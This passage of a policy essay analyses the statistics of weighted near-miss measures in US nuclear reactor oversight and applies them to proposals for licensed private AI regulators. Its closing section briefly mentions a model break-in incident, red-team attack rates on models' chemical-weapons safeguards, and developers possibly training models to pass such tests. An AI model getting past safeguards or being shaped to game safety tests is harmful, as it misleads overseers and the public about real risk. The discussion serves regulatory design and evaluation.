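The effective number of events is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Two of the 74 precursors each contribute 32.5% of the weighted total, and the other 72 contribute about 0.49% each, so the effective number is 100² ÷ (2 × 32.5² + 72 × 0.49²), or about 4.7. The weighted total is about as imprecise as a count of five events.

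To detect a change, a regulator compares a period before it with an equally long period after it. Suppose the regulator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change. If *r* is the new risk divided by the old risk, and *n* is the effective number of events per year before the change, each period must last about

years = (1.98 ÷ (1 − √*r*))² ÷ *n*

For the plain count *n* is 7.4, and for the weighted total it is 0.47.

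| Change in the true risk | Years in each period, plain count | Years in each period, weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by three-quarters | 2 | 33 |
| Falls by half | 6 | 97 |
| Doubles | 3 | 49 |
| Triples | 1 | 16 |

With ten years on each side, the count could reveal a fall of about 40% or a rise of about 50%. The weighted total could reveal a rise only if the risk nearly quadrupled. It could not reliably reveal any fall, because a decade without large events is fairly common even when the risk has not fallen.

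This comparison favours the count because it assumes that all precursors become more or less frequent together. If only the large events tripled, from two a decade to six, the true risk would rise to 2.3 times its old level, but the expected count would only go from 74 to 78. A test of the count would detect a change about 6% of the time, barely more than its false-alarm rate. A test of the weighted total would do better, but would still miss the change more than two-thirds of the time.

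Yearly totals are even less reliable. In Travers's figures, the ASP index fell fiftyfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ in 1996 to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ in 1997, then rose almost thirteenfold in 1998. Most of the 1996 figure came from one event, the loss of power at Catawba 2, so Travers used the index only for rough comparisons.

### Reading the American trend

These limits affect two conclusions the NRC has drawn from its precursors. Hunter takes the lack of a rising trend from 2015 to 2024 as a sign that plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. A test of the count would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the frequency of all precursors halfway through the decade, so the steady count is useful evidence against a general decline in safety. A test of the weighted total would have had only about a 10% chance of detecting the same change, so its lack of a trend adds almost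 no evidence.

The other conclusion helped to justify the 2026 cut in inspections. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the agency's executive director for operations, told the commissioners that the number of precursors a year had fallen by about 60% over 25 years. King considered this evidence of fewer high-risk events and a reason to reduce oversight. But the figure counts every precursor equally, so it shows little about the most severe events.

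King could have made a stronger argument from the severe events alone. At the rate Travers reported in 1999, we would expect about nine significant precursors from 2003 to 2025. The NRC lists none, and the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 10,000. Even if Duane Arnold had gone over the limit, the probability of so few would be about 1 in 1,000. Severe precursors therefore seem to have become much rarer, although it took decades of data to show this. The decline doesn't establish that the remaining risk will stay low with 38% fewer inspection hours.

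### Judging a single plant

Individual plants have far too few precursors for a fair comparison. With 74 precursors across the country in ten years, the average reactor had fewer than one. Hunter notes that the two reactors at South Texas had one precursor between them before 2024 and then three in that year. But even if every reactor were equally safe and precursors were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of some American site having three in a single year at least once in a decade.

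The NRC assesses plants by the number and seriousness of inspection findings and by performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, rather than by the total weight of their near misses. For 2025 it put 90 of 95 reactors in the best of five categories, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). These categories identify plants that need more attention but can't show which of the 90 is safest.

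### Why a total can move when safety has not

Revising a risk model can change the weights. Adding hazards raises some of them, as when the NRC began to include earthquakes and high winds, while crediting new equipment lowers them. At Duane Arnold, counting the FLEX equipment cut the CCDP to about a tenth of its value without that equipment. The lower weight reflects a real improvement, but overstates it if the equipment works less well than the model assumes.

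The same question applies to the most serious inspection findings, those rated above Green. King reports that these have been about 70% less common since 2015 than in 2000 to 2014, and attributes much of the fall to plant modifications that make any given equipment failure less dangerous. Equipment could therefore be failing as often as before, even though serious findings have become less common. King attributes another part of the fall to revised thresholds for security findings.

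The number of Green findings has depended partly on what inspectors consider too minor to record. The NRC's regions differed so much on this that the agency gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015. Problems that became apparent by affecting the plant have fallen by 25% to 50% over the past 20 years. Problems that inspectors had to find fell much more sharply from 2015 to 2020, then rose more sharply. The pandemic also disrupted inspections in 2020. King therefore relied less on Green findings than on precursors and sudden reactor shutdowns, which leave little room for interpretation and have roughly halved.

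The NRC changed the threshold for a finding again on May 18, 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). For example, a fault is now minor, and so not a finding, if the affected safety system kept working without repairs or other special measures. The change does not affect how the NRC grades findings above Green, so it should not directly alter the number of precursors. But Green findings from 2025 and 2027 will not be directly comparable.

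Changes in reporting can lower the count without any change in safety. Inspection findings are the source of about half of recent precursors, so if they fell in proportion to inspection hours, the 38% cut in those hours would lower the count by about 19%. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the events also produce a report from the plant. Still, the NRC used a falling count to justify fewer inspections, which could make the count fall further.

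Late discoveries can also change past totals. A radiation event at a Kansas City hospital in fiscal year 2023 was not identified as a possible abnormal occurrence until July 2025, a delay the NRC attributes to a staff oversight.

Reactor operators' comments can lower the weights used to judge them. In 1998 the NRC identified 11 potential precursors, and one dropped below the threshold after the agency reanalysed it in response to the licensee's comments. That correction may well have been right. But a licensee has much more reason to point out errors that make a weight too high than errors that make it too low, so this process will tend to lower the total even if every correction is sound.

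The NRC is in a similar position, since it calculates the weights that determine whether it meets its own goal. Nothing suggests that it has adjusted a weight to meet the goal, and it publishes its analyses so that others can check them. But when one assumption can move an event across the limit, an outside assessor would make the result easier to trust.

### Weighted targets for private AI regulators

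*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private companies to regulate AI. AI developers would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, let the regulators find the best way to achieve them, and withdraw the licence of any that failed.

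The proposal depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. It could count common harms, such as crashes involving driverless cars. But counting wouldn't work for catastrophes, because careful and negligent private regulators would both have perfect records until the first disaster.

The best argument for weighted near misses is that they could fill this gap. They happen before the disaster, so the government could act in time. Weighting would also stop a private regulator from meeting its target by preventing hundreds of trivial errors while ignoring a serious one. Because the target would be based on risk rather than procedures, a regulator could try new methods, such as constant monitoring of AI agents, and get credit if they worked.

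Having too few events is a serious statistical obstacle, and splitting an industry among several regulators leaves each with fewer. If five private regulators had divided America's reactors equally, the government would need nearly 80 years of data to show that one had three times the risk of another. AI will produce far more near misses than nuclear power, which helps unless a few of them dominate the total. A private regulator with 1,000 events that each had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, and one event that had a one-in-a-hundred chance, would have an effective number of only 1.2 events.

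The weights would also be open to dispute. The illustrative figures for the Claude Mythos 5 break-in ranged from 0.00001 to 0.125. Under a target of 0.01 a year, the same event could use a thousandth of the annual allowance or 12.5 times the whole allowance. With a licence at stake, both the developer and its regulator would argue for the low figure.

Incentives to hide events may be a bigger problem than disputes over weights. Under a weighted target, a regulator that searched developers' records thoroughly would look worse than one that didn't. Developers would also choose and pay their own regulators, so they could move to whichever one gave the lowest weights.

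For these reasons, neither developers nor private regulators should assign the weights. The government could do it, or set up an independent body funded by a levy on all developers, so that no developer could withdraw its fee over a high score. That body would need access to the developers' records and would have to search random samples of them for unreported events. It would also need to apply one method to every regulator's events and recalculate earlier years whenever the method changed. US aviation has a partial precedent, in which NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the FAA so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes directly to the agency that can penalise them.

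Even with an independent assessor, it would be safer for a government to use the weights to start an investigation than to withdraw a licence automatically. A single high-weight event is a good reason to examine how a private regulator supervised the developer, but it is poor evidence of that regulator's average performance.

For numerical targets, the government could use measurements that need less judgement, such as the share of near misses that a regulator had found before the independent body did. It could also test the barriers directly, as Gray Swan does. About 270 independent attempts on each model would usually distinguish failure rates of 1.4% and 5.7%, Gray Swan's estimates for two models' chemical-weapons safeguards. Developers might train their models to pass such a test, so the independent body would have to keep changing the attacks.
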